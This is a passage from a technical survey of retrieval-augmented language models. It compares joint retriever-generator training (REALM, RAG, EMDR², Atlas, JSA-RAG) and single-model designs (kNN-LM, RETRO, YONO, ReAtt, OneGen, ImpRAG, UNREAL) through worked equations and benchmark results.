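Some label-free warm-start methods compress a passage into a vector and train a second network to rebuild the passage from it. *xPRT* (2026) argues that this does not train the vector to predict text its encoder has not read, even though retrieval needs this relation between a passage and a question. The *xPRT* objective instead uses other text from the same document.

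### Hiding names and dates

The warm start teaches a retriever which texts belong together, but not which texts help a model produce an answer. Guu and colleagues therefore added a stage before any question answering, in which the retriever and the reader train together on ordinary text with words hidden. For the gap in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", a passage that mentions "the pyramidion on top" raises the probability of the right word, so it receives a positive weight.

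Most words are poor choices to hide, because the reader can guess them from grammar or the rest of the sentence. If the reader gives the right word a probability of 0.90 with passage A and 0.95 with passage B, and the retriever's probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are only −0.013 and +0.013. REALM therefore hides names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969". It finds the names with a trained tagger and the dates with a fixed text pattern.

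The choice of which words to hide had a large effect. The table shows results on the Natural Questions development set, with Recall@5 measured before the system trained on any questions.

| Version | Exact match | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start only (ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Random single tokens hidden | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Random spans hidden | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Names and dates hidden | 38.2 | 38.5 |

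The increase in Recall@5 from 13.9% to 38.5% comes entirely from training on unlabelled text. This training also improved the reader. Guu and colleagues replaced either the trained retriever or the trained reader with its warm-start version, then fine-tuned the system as usual. The system scored 37.4% with only the trained retriever and 35.3% with only the trained reader.

REALM also adds an empty passage, called the null document, to the retrieved ones. If a gap needs no outside knowledge, the credit can go to the null document instead of to an unrelated passage. The difference between $\log p(y\mid x,z)$ and its value with the null document measures how much the passage $z$ helps. Guu and colleagues found that this measure rose steadily during training and predicted question-answering performance better than the overall likelihood did.

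REALM also excludes the passage that the masked sentence came from, since the reader could copy the missing word from it. If this happened often, the retriever would learn to look for exact copies of the sentence.

In one example, the hidden word is "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT without retrieval gave the right word a probability of about $10^{-14}$. REALM gave it a probability of 1.0 after reading a passage explaining that 257 is a Fermat prime and that a regular polygon with 257 sides is therefore constructible. Averaged over all eight candidate passages, the probability was 0.129. If nearly all of that came from the one good passage, the retriever had given that passage a probability of about 13%, and the passage's update weight would be about +0.87.

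On the Natural Questions test set, REALM scored 39.2% after pre-training on Wikipedia and 40.4% after pre-training on news articles, searching Wikipedia in both cases. So the pre-training text doesn't have to come from the collection the system searches.

### An index that goes out of date

Every time training changes the passage encoder, the vectors in the index no longer match the ones the encoder would produce. Re-encoding 13 million passages after each step takes far too much computation.

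While REALM trains the model, a parallel job encodes the whole collection with a recent copy of the weights and builds a new index, which takes about 500 training steps. Meanwhile, REALM uses the old index only to choose the top passages, then encodes those passages again with the current weights to compute their probabilities and updates. A slightly stale index may therefore cause it to miss a good passage but does not corrupt the calculation. With an index 30 times staler, exact match fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, and Recall@5 from 38.5% to 15.1%.

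Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) estimated the cost in *Atlas*, a system that trains a dense retriever jointly with a Fusion-in-Decoder generator. A rebuild runs all $N$ passages through the retriever once. Each training step runs $K$ passages for each of $B$ questions through the generator, and costs about four times as much as simply reading them. If the system rebuilds the index every $R$ steps, the extra cost relative to training is

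$$\frac{N\cdot P_{\text{retriever}}}{4\cdot B\cdot K\cdot R\cdot P_{\text{generator}}}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in each model. Their generator had about 25 times as many weights as their retriever. With 37 million passages, batches of 64, 20 passages per question and a rebuild every 1,000 steps, the extra cost is about 30%.

Rebuilding the index is practical in a long pre-training run but not when adapting a system to a small task. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned on 64 training examples for 50 steps with batches of 32. By the same formula, and with 20 passages per question, a single rebuild would take nearly 12 times as much computation as the fine-tuning.

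The alternative is to fix the passage encoder and train only the question encoder, so the index never goes stale. ORQA does this throughout, and REALM does it once pre-training is over. Izacard and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks. With 64 examples, training only the question encoder gave a better average score than training both encoders (45.7 against 44.1), probably because it was less prone to overfitting. With 1,024 examples, it was slightly worse (51.0 against 51.7).

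A fixed passage encoder limits what the retriever can learn. Training can move a question's vector towards some passage vectors and away from others, but it can't change the passage vectors. If the encoder gives two passages nearly the same vector, they will get nearly the same score for every question, however long training continues.

### One passage for the whole answer, or one for each token

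Lewis and colleagues' RAG applies this kind of training to BART, which writes answers freely, whereas ORQA and REALM copy spans from retrieved passages. RAG starts with DPR's retriever, keeps its passage encoder and index fixed, and trains the question encoder and BART together on input-output pairs. This joint training uses no labels marking which passages to retrieve, but DPR's retriever had already been trained with such labels on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. RAG is therefore weaker evidence than ORQA or REALM that a system can do without these labels.

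An answer with several tokens raises a question that doesn't come up when the system copies a span from a single passage, namely whether one passage should account for the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues tried both options. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the complete answer under each passage and then averages:

$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

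RAG-Token averages over the passages at each token and then multiplies the results:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. The two formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product, but they can give quite different results.

Take an answer of two tokens and two passages with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The first passage supports the first token, so the tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The second passage supports the second token, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of

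$$0.6\times0.9\times0.1+0.4\times0.1\times0.9=0.09$$

and RAG-Token gives it

$$(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1)\times(0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.9)=0.58\times0.42\approx0.24$$

RAG-Token is more than twice as likely as RAG-Sequence to produce an answer that draws on both passages. If instead both tokens had a probability of 0.9 under the first passage and 0.1 under the second, RAG-Sequence would give the answer a higher probability than RAG-Token, 0.49 against 0.34.

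The results roughly follow this pattern. On question answering, where one passage usually contains the answer, RAG-Sequence scored slightly higher than RAG-Token on three of the four datasets (44.5% to 44.1% on Natural Questions). RAG-Token did better at writing *Jeopardy!* quiz questions, which often combine two facts. When it wrote a clue about Hemingway, one passage received most of the weight as it began the title "A Farewell to Arms" and another as it began "The Sun Also Rises". After the first token of each title, the weight spread out again, since BART could complete the titles from its own parameters.

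The formula that makes RAG-Token flexible also creates a risk. In the example, the two-token answer has a probability of at most 0.09 under either passage alone, but 0.24 under the mixture. This helps when the passages complement each other, but when they disagree, the model can join half of one claim to half of another.

The two versions also differ in how they generate an answer. RAG-Token produces a single probability for each next token, so it works with ordinary beam search, which extends several promising partial answers at once. RAG-Sequence has to run a separate search for each passage and then combine the candidates. When an answer turns up for some passages but not others, Lewis and colleagues either run the generator again to compute the missing probabilities or, to save time, treat them as zero.

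### Replacing the index after training

Joint training could in principle tie a generator to the collection it trained on. Lewis and colleagues tested this by running their trained Natural Questions model with two indexes, one built from Wikipedia in December 2016 and one from December 2018. They asked it about 82 positions whose holders had changed between those dates, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

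| Index | Leaders of 2016 | Leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model was about equally accurate for both years when the index matched the year, and it was rarely right when the index didn't. The higher of the two mismatched scores, 12%, may just reflect that 2018 articles often still name the previous officeholder. The test is small enough that a single question changes a score by more than a percentage point.

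Izacard and colleagues ran a larger version with 806 test questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for. They fine-tuned Atlas on the 2017 answers with a 2017 index, and it gave the 2017 answer 57.7% of the time. When they swapped in a 2020 index without further training, it gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. A T5 model of the same size with no retrieval gave the 2017 answer only 12.1% of the time.

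Replacing the index does not always update a model's answers. Guu and colleagues found that REALM filled the gap in "___ is the prime minister of United Kingdom" with "Thatcher" whether it searched Wikipedia from 2018 or from 2020, perhaps because her name appears so often in the encyclopedia. The tests show that a jointly trained model can still be updated by replacing its index, but a pipeline with separately trained parts can be updated just as easily, so this ability is not a reason to prefer joint training.

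### Training with many passages at once

REALM and RAG process one passage at a time, which makes it easy to sum over passages. Fusion-in-Decoder reads many passages together, so the hidden variable becomes a set of passages, and there are far too many possible sets to sum over. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021) addressed this with EMDR², a method introduced in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*.

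It adapts expectation-maximisation, a general procedure for models with a hidden quantity. The procedure estimates the hidden quantity from the current model and the data, updates the model as if the estimate were correct, and repeats. EMDR² maximises

$$\log p(y\mid x,Z)+\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,z_k)\,p(z_k\mid x)$$

where $Z$ is the set of the top $K$ passages, typically 50. The first term trains the generator on all 50 together, exactly as it will work in use. The second trains the retriever. For this term the generator reads each passage alone, just to score how well it predicts the answer, and its weights do not change. The retriever's updates therefore follow the same rule as REALM's.

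Scoring passages one by one is a simplification that can undervalue passages needed for multi-hop questions. For the question about the birthplace of the writer of *Gigli*, the passage that names the writer would earn little credit because it doesn't make the city any more likely on its own, even though the generator needs it to use the other passage.

EMDR² produced the clearest evidence that joint training can replace context labels. Sachan and colleagues started joint training from two retrievers. One was trained only on unlabelled text, first with the Inverse Cloze Task and then by predicting hidden names, and the other was DPR, trained with labels. On the Natural Questions development set, the label-free retriever initially had an answer in its top 50 passages for 66.4% of questions, and DPR for 82.3%. After joint training, both reached 86.3%. Exact match was 50.3% when training started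 from the label-free retriever and 50.0% when it started from DPR. Final recall was also nearly identical for the two on TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

Starting without labels took a lot of computing. Sachan and colleagues ran 100,000 steps of the Inverse Cloze Task and another 82,000 steps on hidden names, and rebuilt the index every 500 steps on a machine with 16 GPUs to keep it current.

### Other signals from the generator

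Joint training requires some measure of how useful each passage is to the generator. Izacard and colleagues pre-trained versions of Atlas with four different measures and compared them on question answering, dialogue and fact checking. The table gives the average score after fine-tuning on 64 or 1,024 examples.

| Measure of a passage's usefulness | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the generator attended to it | 43.0 | 51.4 |
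| EMDR²'s retriever term | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Probability of the answer given that passage alone | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| How much worse the prediction got without it | 43.7 | 50.8 |

They found no systematic difference among the measures. They chose the third, which they call perplexity distillation, because it was more stable in training than the first two and required less computation than the last.

Perplexity distillation closely resembles EMDR² but drops the retriever's prior, so it trains the retriever to match a target distribution proportional to $p(y\mid x,z)$. In the earlier example with answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, the target is 0.22 for passage A and 0.78 for B, while the posterior was 0.30 and 0.70. The difference matters most when the passages are equally useful. Suppose the retriever's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the generator does equally well with either passage. The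 posterior is then also 0.6 and 0.4, so EMDR² leaves the retriever unchanged, whereas perplexity distillation pulls both probabilities towards 0.5.

*Learning What to Recall* (2026) makes this objection while applying the same kind of training to world models, which predict how an environment will change. Its world models retrieve from a memory of past events. The practical evidence is mixed. Sachan and colleagues tried a version without the prior, and it scored slightly lower than EMDR² on Natural Questions (49.9% against 50.4%). On WebQuestions the training diverged, and it scored 28.8% against 49.9%. Izacard and colleagues found the version without the prior more stable, but they compared the two in pre-training on large amounts of text. WebQuestions has only about 3,400 training questions, so the amount of data may explain the disagreement.

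Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) showed in *REPLUG* that a similar signal works even when nobody can change the generator. Their retriever finds 20 documents for a piece of text, and a frozen language model computes the probability of the actual continuation given each one. Training then teaches the retriever to give higher scores to the documents that made the continuation more probable. Only the retriever learns, so this is not fully joint training. But the method needs only the language model's output probabilities, so it can use a commercial model that exposes them.

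REPLUG trained its retriever on 800,000 pieces of text, using the first 128 tokens of each as the query and the next 128 as the continuation. Curie, a GPT-3 model, scored each retrieved document by how much it helped predict the continuation. The trained retriever also helped models it had not trained with. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, it reduced prediction error by 7.7% on average, compared with 4.7% for the same retriever before this training. That suggests much of what makes a document useful to one language model also makes it useful to others.

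### Proposing passages with the answer in hand

All the methods so far choose their candidate passages from the question alone. If the retriever misses a useful passage, training cannot reward that passage, however usefulness is measured. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called JSA-RAG.

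One joint training method adds a second retriever that reads the answer along with the question, which makes the right passage easier to find. This retriever is useful only in training, because the answer is unknown when the system is in use. On OR-QuAC, a set of conversational questions with annotated passages, it ranked the right passage first 46.9% of the time after training, compared with 39.6% for the ordinary retriever.

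The second retriever draws passages at random, with probability $q(z\mid x,y)$, and a sampling procedure decides which ones to accept. Each passage has an importance

$$w(z)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)}{q(z\mid x,y)}$$

The procedure holds one current passage. Each new passage replaces it with a probability equal to the new passage's importance divided by the current one's, or with certainty if the new one is more important. After 50 rounds, the passages it held serve as makeshift context labels for training both retrievers and the generator.

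If the second retriever proposes the same two passages, A and B, equally often, A has importance 0.12/0.5 = 0.24 and B has 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. A move from A to B always succeeds, while a move from B to A succeeds 43% of the time. Over many rounds the procedure holds B 70% of the time, which equals the posterior probability calculated earlier. The method assigns the same credit as REALM, but it can also find passages that the ordinary retriever ranks too low.

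Cao and colleagues compared it with ordinary top-$k$ training, using Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, as the generator. Exact match rose from 72.8% to 75.2% on TriviaQA, but only from 50.5% to 51.1% on Natural Questions.

In their main tests, Cao and colleagues kept the passage encoder fixed, as Lewis and colleagues had done. On OR-QuAC, which has only 68,000 passages, they also trained the passage encoder and rebuilt the index every 100 steps. The share of questions for which the right passage ranked first rose from 40.4% to 49.4% for JSA-RAG and from 39.0% to 47.8% for ordinary top-$k$ training. Training the passage encoder therefore mattered far more than the choice between JSA-RAG and top-$k$ training. Each rebuild took less than two minutes, but larger collections take longer, and they left those to future work.

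### What the answer can and cannot teach

The strongest argument for joint training is that answers are much easier to get than evidence labels. A fact checker, for example, can learn from claims and verdicts without a list of the sources behind each verdict. Lewis and colleagues trained RAG this way on FEVER, then compared the passages it retrieved with the evidence annotators had marked. The top passage came from a marked article in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. DPR's earlier training on labelled questions must have helped, but RAG never saw evidence labels for the claims.

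Training on answers can also reward useful passages that automatic labels miss, since those labels accept only passages that contain the answer string. Izacard and colleagues looked at 50 exam questions that Atlas had answered correctly. For 26% of them, a retrieved passage stated everything needed to answer. For another 44%, the passages offered only partial help, such as the context of a quotation or a figure that ruled out some of the options. Joint training can credit such partial help in proportion to its effect.

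But joint training rewards any passage that makes the right answer more probable, even if the passage doesn't support that answer. If the passage on Alabama's food tax makes the generator more likely to write "seven", it earns a positive weight, though a careful annotator would never have chosen it. The signal is also weak when the generator can already answer the question without retrieval, because every passage then looks about equally useful. REALM can avoid this by choosing which words to hide, but a system trained on a fixed set of questions can't. A larger generator can answer more questions without retrieval, so its retriever will get a weaker training signal.

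Izacard and colleagues note that the probability of an answer may vary little from one passage to another, especially when the answer is long. They use a temperature setting to exaggerate the differences. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 given one passage and 0.95 given another, perplexity distillation gives the passages targets of 0.49 and 0.51. A temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.37 and 0.63. This gives the retriever a clearer signal, but it magnifies accidental differences between passages as much as real ones.

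## The case for retrieval and generation in a single model

Joint training updates the retriever and the generator together, but they remain two networks. Other designs build retrieval more deeply into the language model. They differ in where the retrieved material enters, and the simplest adds it after the model has computed its own next-token probabilities.

### Mixing at the output

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, started from a finished language model and changed none of its weights. They ran it once over a text collection and stored one entry for every token. An entry pairs the token with the vector of 1,024 numbers that the model's last layer computes from the words before it. To predict a word, their system, kNN-LM, computes the same kind of vector for the current text $x$, finds the 1,024 entries with the closest vectors, and turns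 the distances into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{-d_j}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the token stored in entry $i$ and $d_i$ is the squared distance between its vector and the current one. The system then mixes these probabilities with the model's own:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

One of their test sentences describes a singer's first operatic role, in 1909, as Micaela "in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The model alone gives "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. The closest stored entry comes from a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's", which also continues with "Carmen". That entry gets 0.356 of the neighbours' probability. Another neighbour, which continues with "opera", gets 0.094. All the neighbours that continue with "Carmen" add up to 0.624.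 With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the best value on this dataset, the result is

$$0.25\times0.624+0.75\times0.167=0.156+0.125=0.281$$

If no neighbour has the right word, the word keeps three quarters of its original probability, so a useless search does little harm. A good match can raise the probability many times over, from 0.025 to 0.27 in a sentence about Anzac Day that nearly repeats one in the training text.

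Khandelwal and colleagues found that retrieval lowered a language model's perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the system searched only the text the model had trained on. They also gave a model trained on 100 million tokens a store of 3 billion tokens to search. Its perplexity was 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

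Looking text up may explain only part of the first result. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations, without any search, recovers 55% of the improvement. It also reports that an approximate search worked better than an exact one, which would be odd if the benefit came entirely from finding the closest text. This criticism applies to searching the model's own training text and is weaker when the store contains text the model has never seen.

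kNN-LM also never reads what it finds. The neighbours vote on the next word, so the system cannot combine a fact in one passage with a fact in another.

### Reading in the middle layers

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a system in which the language model uses retrieved text while it generates. RETRO cuts text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar chunks and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. A small encoder turns the fetched text into vectors. Starting at the sixth layer, every third layer of the language model has a cross-attention step, in which the tokens being generated attend to those vectors. The model uses the text retrieved for one chunk to generate the next, because it cannot search with a chunk it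 has not generated yet.

RETRO therefore searches many times in a long text, and does so throughout pre-training. Storing one vector per chunk also makes the index much smaller. Borgeaud and colleagues calculate that for 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes and RETRO needs 215 gigabytes. RETRO's full database of about 1.75 trillion tokens takes 93 terabytes.

With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. Some of the improvement on standard tests comes from copying. For example, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell to 3.92 with the full database, partly because the database overlapped with the test articles.

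RETRO was weaker at question answering. It scored 45.5% on Natural Questions, above the 30.4% of a similar model without retrieval but below the 51.4% of Fusion-in-Decoder, which has about a tenth as many weights. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that RETRO relies less on the retrieved text when it writes an answer than Fusion-in-Decoder does.

RETRO searches with a separate BERT model, so only the reading is integrated into the language model. Because BERT's weights are fixed, training the language model never makes the index stale. A developer can also add retrieval to an existing model by freezing its weights and training only the new parts, which make up less than 10% of the largest model's weights. This training used 3% as many text sequences as the original pre-training.

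### One transformer that searches and reads

Attention in a transformer resembles retrieval. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. A retriever also scores passages with an inner product, so one attention layer could in principle attend to a whole collection of passages. But the passage vectors must exist before the question arrives, so the layers below that one have to process questions and passages separately.

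*You Only Need One Model for Open-domain Question Answering* (Lee, Kedia and colleagues, 2021) describes YONO, a single model built from T5 that retrieves, reranks and reads passages. Its first 12 encoder layers encode the question and each passage separately, and an attention score selects the passages. The next four layers process the question together with each selected passage and rerank the passages. The last eight layers and a short decoder then read the best ones, as in Fusion-in-Decoder.

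Choosing the top passages is a discrete step, so gradients can't pass through it. YONO instead trains the selection scores to match how strongly the decoder attended to each passage, one of the signals that Izacard and colleagues later tested in Atlas. YONO first pre-trains on sentences with a name hidden, automatically labelling a neighbouring passage that contains the name as the context. Fine-tuning then needs only questions and answers.

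YONO scored 53.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 52.5% for EMDR², a jointly trained pair of networks with the same total of 440 million weights. A separate test of the effect of sharing layers compared YONO's reader with a stand-alone reader that was the same size as YONO's reading layers and was given the same passages. YONO's reader scored 51.4% on the development set, and the stand-alone reader scored 48.0%. The shared reader does better because it uses the output of the 16 layers beneath it, which the system has to run anyway.

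Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval as Attention*, did without the special pre-training. They first tested whether T5's attention could already search. The best of the attention heads they examined (a head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) ranked a passage containing the answer in the top ten for 43.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, against 55.5% for BM25. They then trained the model to search well, and called the resulting system ReAtt.

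ReAtt scores a passage by finding the passage token with the highest attention score for each question token, then averaging these maximums. If a question has two tokens whose best matches in a passage score 0.9 and 0.5, the passage scores 0.7. Training starts with passages found by BM25, and after each round the model rebuilds the index and uses it to find new passages. The model is trained without labels marking which passages are relevant and, like YONO, learns which ones are useful from the decoder's attention.

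ReAtt reached 54.7% on Natural Questions with 770 million weights, while Fusion-in-Decoder with an improved retriever scored 54.4% with 990 million. Both are small by current standards, but the comparison shows that a single network could match a good pipeline of its time.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how the division of layers matters, in shorter training runs with 24 encoder layers.

| Layers that encode question and passage separately | Recall@5 | Exact match |
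|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 12 | 68.8 | 46.3 |
| 18 | 63.8 | 35.2 |

The model searches badly when it uses only six layers for search. When it uses 18, too few are left for comparing the question with the passages, so it reads badly. Its search also suffers, because the search layers learn from the reader. A pipeline doesn't face this trade-off, since its retriever can grow without taking layers from its reader.

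ReAtt's most striking result comes from adapting it to a new subject. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions and answers from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and exact match rose from 17.2% to 47.2% while its retrieval also improved. When they fine-tuned Lewis and colleagues' RAG in the same way, its retriever stopped finding any relevant passages. But RAG's retriever was already poor on biomedical text, and ReAtt had other advantages, including token-level matching and training on random passages as well as retrieved ones. A two-network system could also use both, so the comparison does not show that sharing weights made the difference.

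### Searching in the middle of a sentence

YONO and ReAtt search once, before they write anything. *OneGen* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lets a language model search while it writes by adding a retrieval token to its vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the system uses the vector the model has just computed for it as the query and compares this query with stored document vectors, which the same model computed earlier. The system adds the best-matching document to the text, and the model continues writing.

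This avoids encoding the query a second time, and it removes the need to rewrite follow-up questions in a conversation. If a user asks about a person and then asks "Who is his wife?", a pipeline has to rewrite the second question before searching, because the search engine can't resolve "his". OneGen's retrieval token comes after the whole conversation, so its vector can already reflect whom the user means.

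OneGen's training uses the ordinary next-token loss for words and a contrastive loss for the retrieval tokens. Using the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, OneGen raised exact match on HotpotQA from 52.8% to 54.8%, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, from 70.0% to 75.0%. The baseline was the same language model with Contriever, an off-the-shelf dense retriever. OneGen's retrieval was trained on examples from these two datasets, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

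OneGen ran 4% to 20% faster than designs that encode the query again, with the largest savings on long queries. It saved more time, from 8% to 41%, on entity linking, which matches names in a text to entries in a knowledge base and can require dozens of searches for a single passage.

### Writing the passages instead of finding them

A model can also answer questions without a document collection. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather than Retrieve*, prompted InstructGPT, a model with 175 billion weights, to write a background document for a question, then gave the document and the question to a reader. This method's only source of knowledge is parametric memory.

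Writing a document before answering helps even though the model learns nothing new by doing so. Language models are pre-trained on continuous prose, and Yu and colleagues argue that writing a document draws out knowledge that a short answer does not. When InstructGPT both wrote and read the document, with no training examples, its exact match score on Natural Questions rose from 20.9% to 28.0%. It scored 28.8% when given a document from Google search instead.

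A generated document can also be easier to use than a retrieved one. For the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", DPR's top passage described the Olympic Games as a festival at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, so the reader has to infer the answer. InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia.

Documents written from the same prompt tend to repeat one another. To get more variety, Yu and colleagues grouped training questions and their documents by similarity and prompted for each new document with examples from a different group. They then trained a Fusion-in-Decoder reader with 3 billion weights on ten documents per question.

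| Source of the ten documents | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, from Wikipedia | 66.3 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| InstructGPT | 71.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |

The generated documents did worse on Natural Questions, mainly because many of its questions have answers that change over time. Using generated and retrieved documents together beat using retrieved documents alone by an average of 5.7 points across the three datasets, so each kind supplied answers that the other missed.

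Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method keeps the weaknesses of parametric memory, such as invented facts and knowledge that is hard to update. If the model has learned something false, it will write a passage that supports it, and an answer drawn from that passage will look well supported.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Later work applies these designs to larger models. *ImpRAG* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights into groups. The first eight layers produce the search vector, so nobody has to write a search query. The middle layers attend to the retrieved passages, and the top layers finish the answer. In one entity-linking example, the task is to name the Wikipedia article for "British" in a news sentence about a German call to boycott British lamb. A pipeline that searches with the whole input finds articles on the wrong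 subject, whereas ImpRAG can learn to search for the relevant part.

ImpRAG provides the cleanest test of whether sharing weights helps, because one of its baselines used a separate copy of the same eight Llama layers as its retriever. ImpRAG beat this baseline by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on four question-answering tasks that resembled the training data, but by 3.6 to 11.5 points on four tasks with unfamiliar formats. Most of that larger advantage came from forming a better query. When the researchers wrote a suitable query template for each unfamiliar task, the baseline matched ImpRAG on three of them and did much better on entity linking (66.1% against 52.6%, with the smaller Llama).

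*UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) went further and left the language model frozen. It takes passage vectors from a middle layer of the model. To build the query vector, it feeds the model the question, some passages found by BM25 and a few learned retrieval tokens, then combines the retrieval tokens' vectors from all the layers. Only the retrieval tokens and the weighting of the layers are trained, which amounts to fewer than 500,000 parameters. The method was tested with four models of 4 to 35 billion parameters on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages.

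On HotpotQA, the best version of UNREAL had all the marked evidence in its top ten passages for 73.2% of questions, compared with 49.1% for the strongest separate retriever and reranker. With a 30-billion-parameter model writing the answers, exact match was 52.6% using UNREAL's passages, 43.3% using the best separate system's and 64.3% using only the correct passages. The differences are large, though the initial BM25 search may explain some of them. For the question about the birthplace of the writer of *Gigli*, a first passage that names the writer gives the query the information it was missing. The training data also came from Wikipedia questions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a company's files.

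UNREAL is a research system, and the wider field still mostly uses two models. *ULME* (2026), which also proposes a unified model, says that retrievers and generators are typically separate models with separate training objectives. Single models have made more progress in search and recommendation. *UniSearch* (2025) gives OneRec, for short videos, and OneSug, for completing search queries, as examples of one generative model replacing the traditional pipeline. These models choose something to show the user, such as a video, rather than writing answers from passages.

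### How much sharing the weights gains

With a single model, a developer has only one network to train, store and run, and the part that searches already represents the question in the form the answering part will use. YONO's shared layers and ImpRAG's results on unfamiliar tasks support this. In principle, the whole system can also learn from the final task alone, without context labels or an existing retriever.

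Among single models, ReAtt comes closest to learning retrieval without labelled passages, with BM25 supplying its first passages. ImpRAG needs an existing retriever to get started, and without one its average exact match fell from 52.5% to 36.2%. OneGen and UNREAL train on labelled passages. EMDR² had already learned to retrieve without such labels using two networks, so learning without them is a benefit of joint training more than of sharing weights.

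The two tasks can also interfere when they share a model. In YONO, answer generation began to overfit the training questions well before retrieval did. Lee, Kedia and colleagues had to reset the model to its pre-trained weights partway through fine-tuning, keeping only the better passages it had learned to find. *Hydra* (2026), a model for documents stored as images, avoids this with a small add-on that it uses only for retrieval, so the original model's writing is unchanged.

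### An index tied to one model

The main drawback of the design appears after training. A vector index works only with the network that produced its vectors, and in a single-model system that network is part of the language model.

| System | What the index holds | What makes it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | One vector per token | A new language model |
| RETRO | One vector per 64-token chunk | A new BERT encoder |
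| YONO | One vector per passage | A change to the first 12 layers |
| ReAtt | One vector per token | A change to the first 13 layers |
| OneGen | One vector per document | A new language model |
| ImpRAG | One vector per passage | A change to the first 8 layers |
| UNREAL | Several vectors per passage | A change at or below the layer it reads |

In a pipeline, a developer can replace the generator and keep the index, but with most single-model systems, the developer must encode the whole collection again for each new model version. The computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so encoding Wikipedia with a 7-billion-weight model such as OneGen's would take about 64 times as much computation as with DPR's passage encoder, which has 110 million weights.

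Re-encoding Wikipedia, which has about 3 billion tokens, takes little computation compared with training a language model, but RETRO's database is nearly 600 times larger. The work may also fall on someone other than the model's developer. If a thousand companies have indexed their files with one model, all of them have to re-encode those files when the developer retires it.

A developer could keep the searching layers fixed between versions and change only the layers above them. The existing index would still work, but the new model would have to build on old layers, and the searching layers would in effect be a separate retriever again.

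Token-level indexes require more storage. The Wikipedia collection that UNREAL uses has about 140 tokens per passage, so an index with one vector per token holds about 140 times as many vectors as an index with one per passage. Compression shrinks the index considerably, and Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced ReAtt's accuracy only slightly.

Access to the model is a harder limit for most users. kNN-LM, OneGen and UNREAL all need vectors from inside the model, and RETRO and ImpRAG change how its layers work. Most commercial models return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. The developers of these models could build retrieval into them, but an outside company would have to use an open-weight model. Of the designs in this section, only generate-then-read works through an ordinary commercial interface, and it doesn't search a collection.

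## The case for letting the model direct its own searches

OneGen lets a model search in the middle of a sentence, but the same model has to do the retrieval, so changing the model means rebuilding the index. A model can also direct an ordinary search engine that shares no weights with it. The surrounding software runs the model's queries and adds the results to its context. The model decides whether to search, what to look for, and whether to search again or answer.

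### A question that one search cannot answer

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" A search with this question finds the Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, but the article doesn't give the country. A reader first has to find out that the company Mack Rides built the ride, and then that Mack Rides is German.

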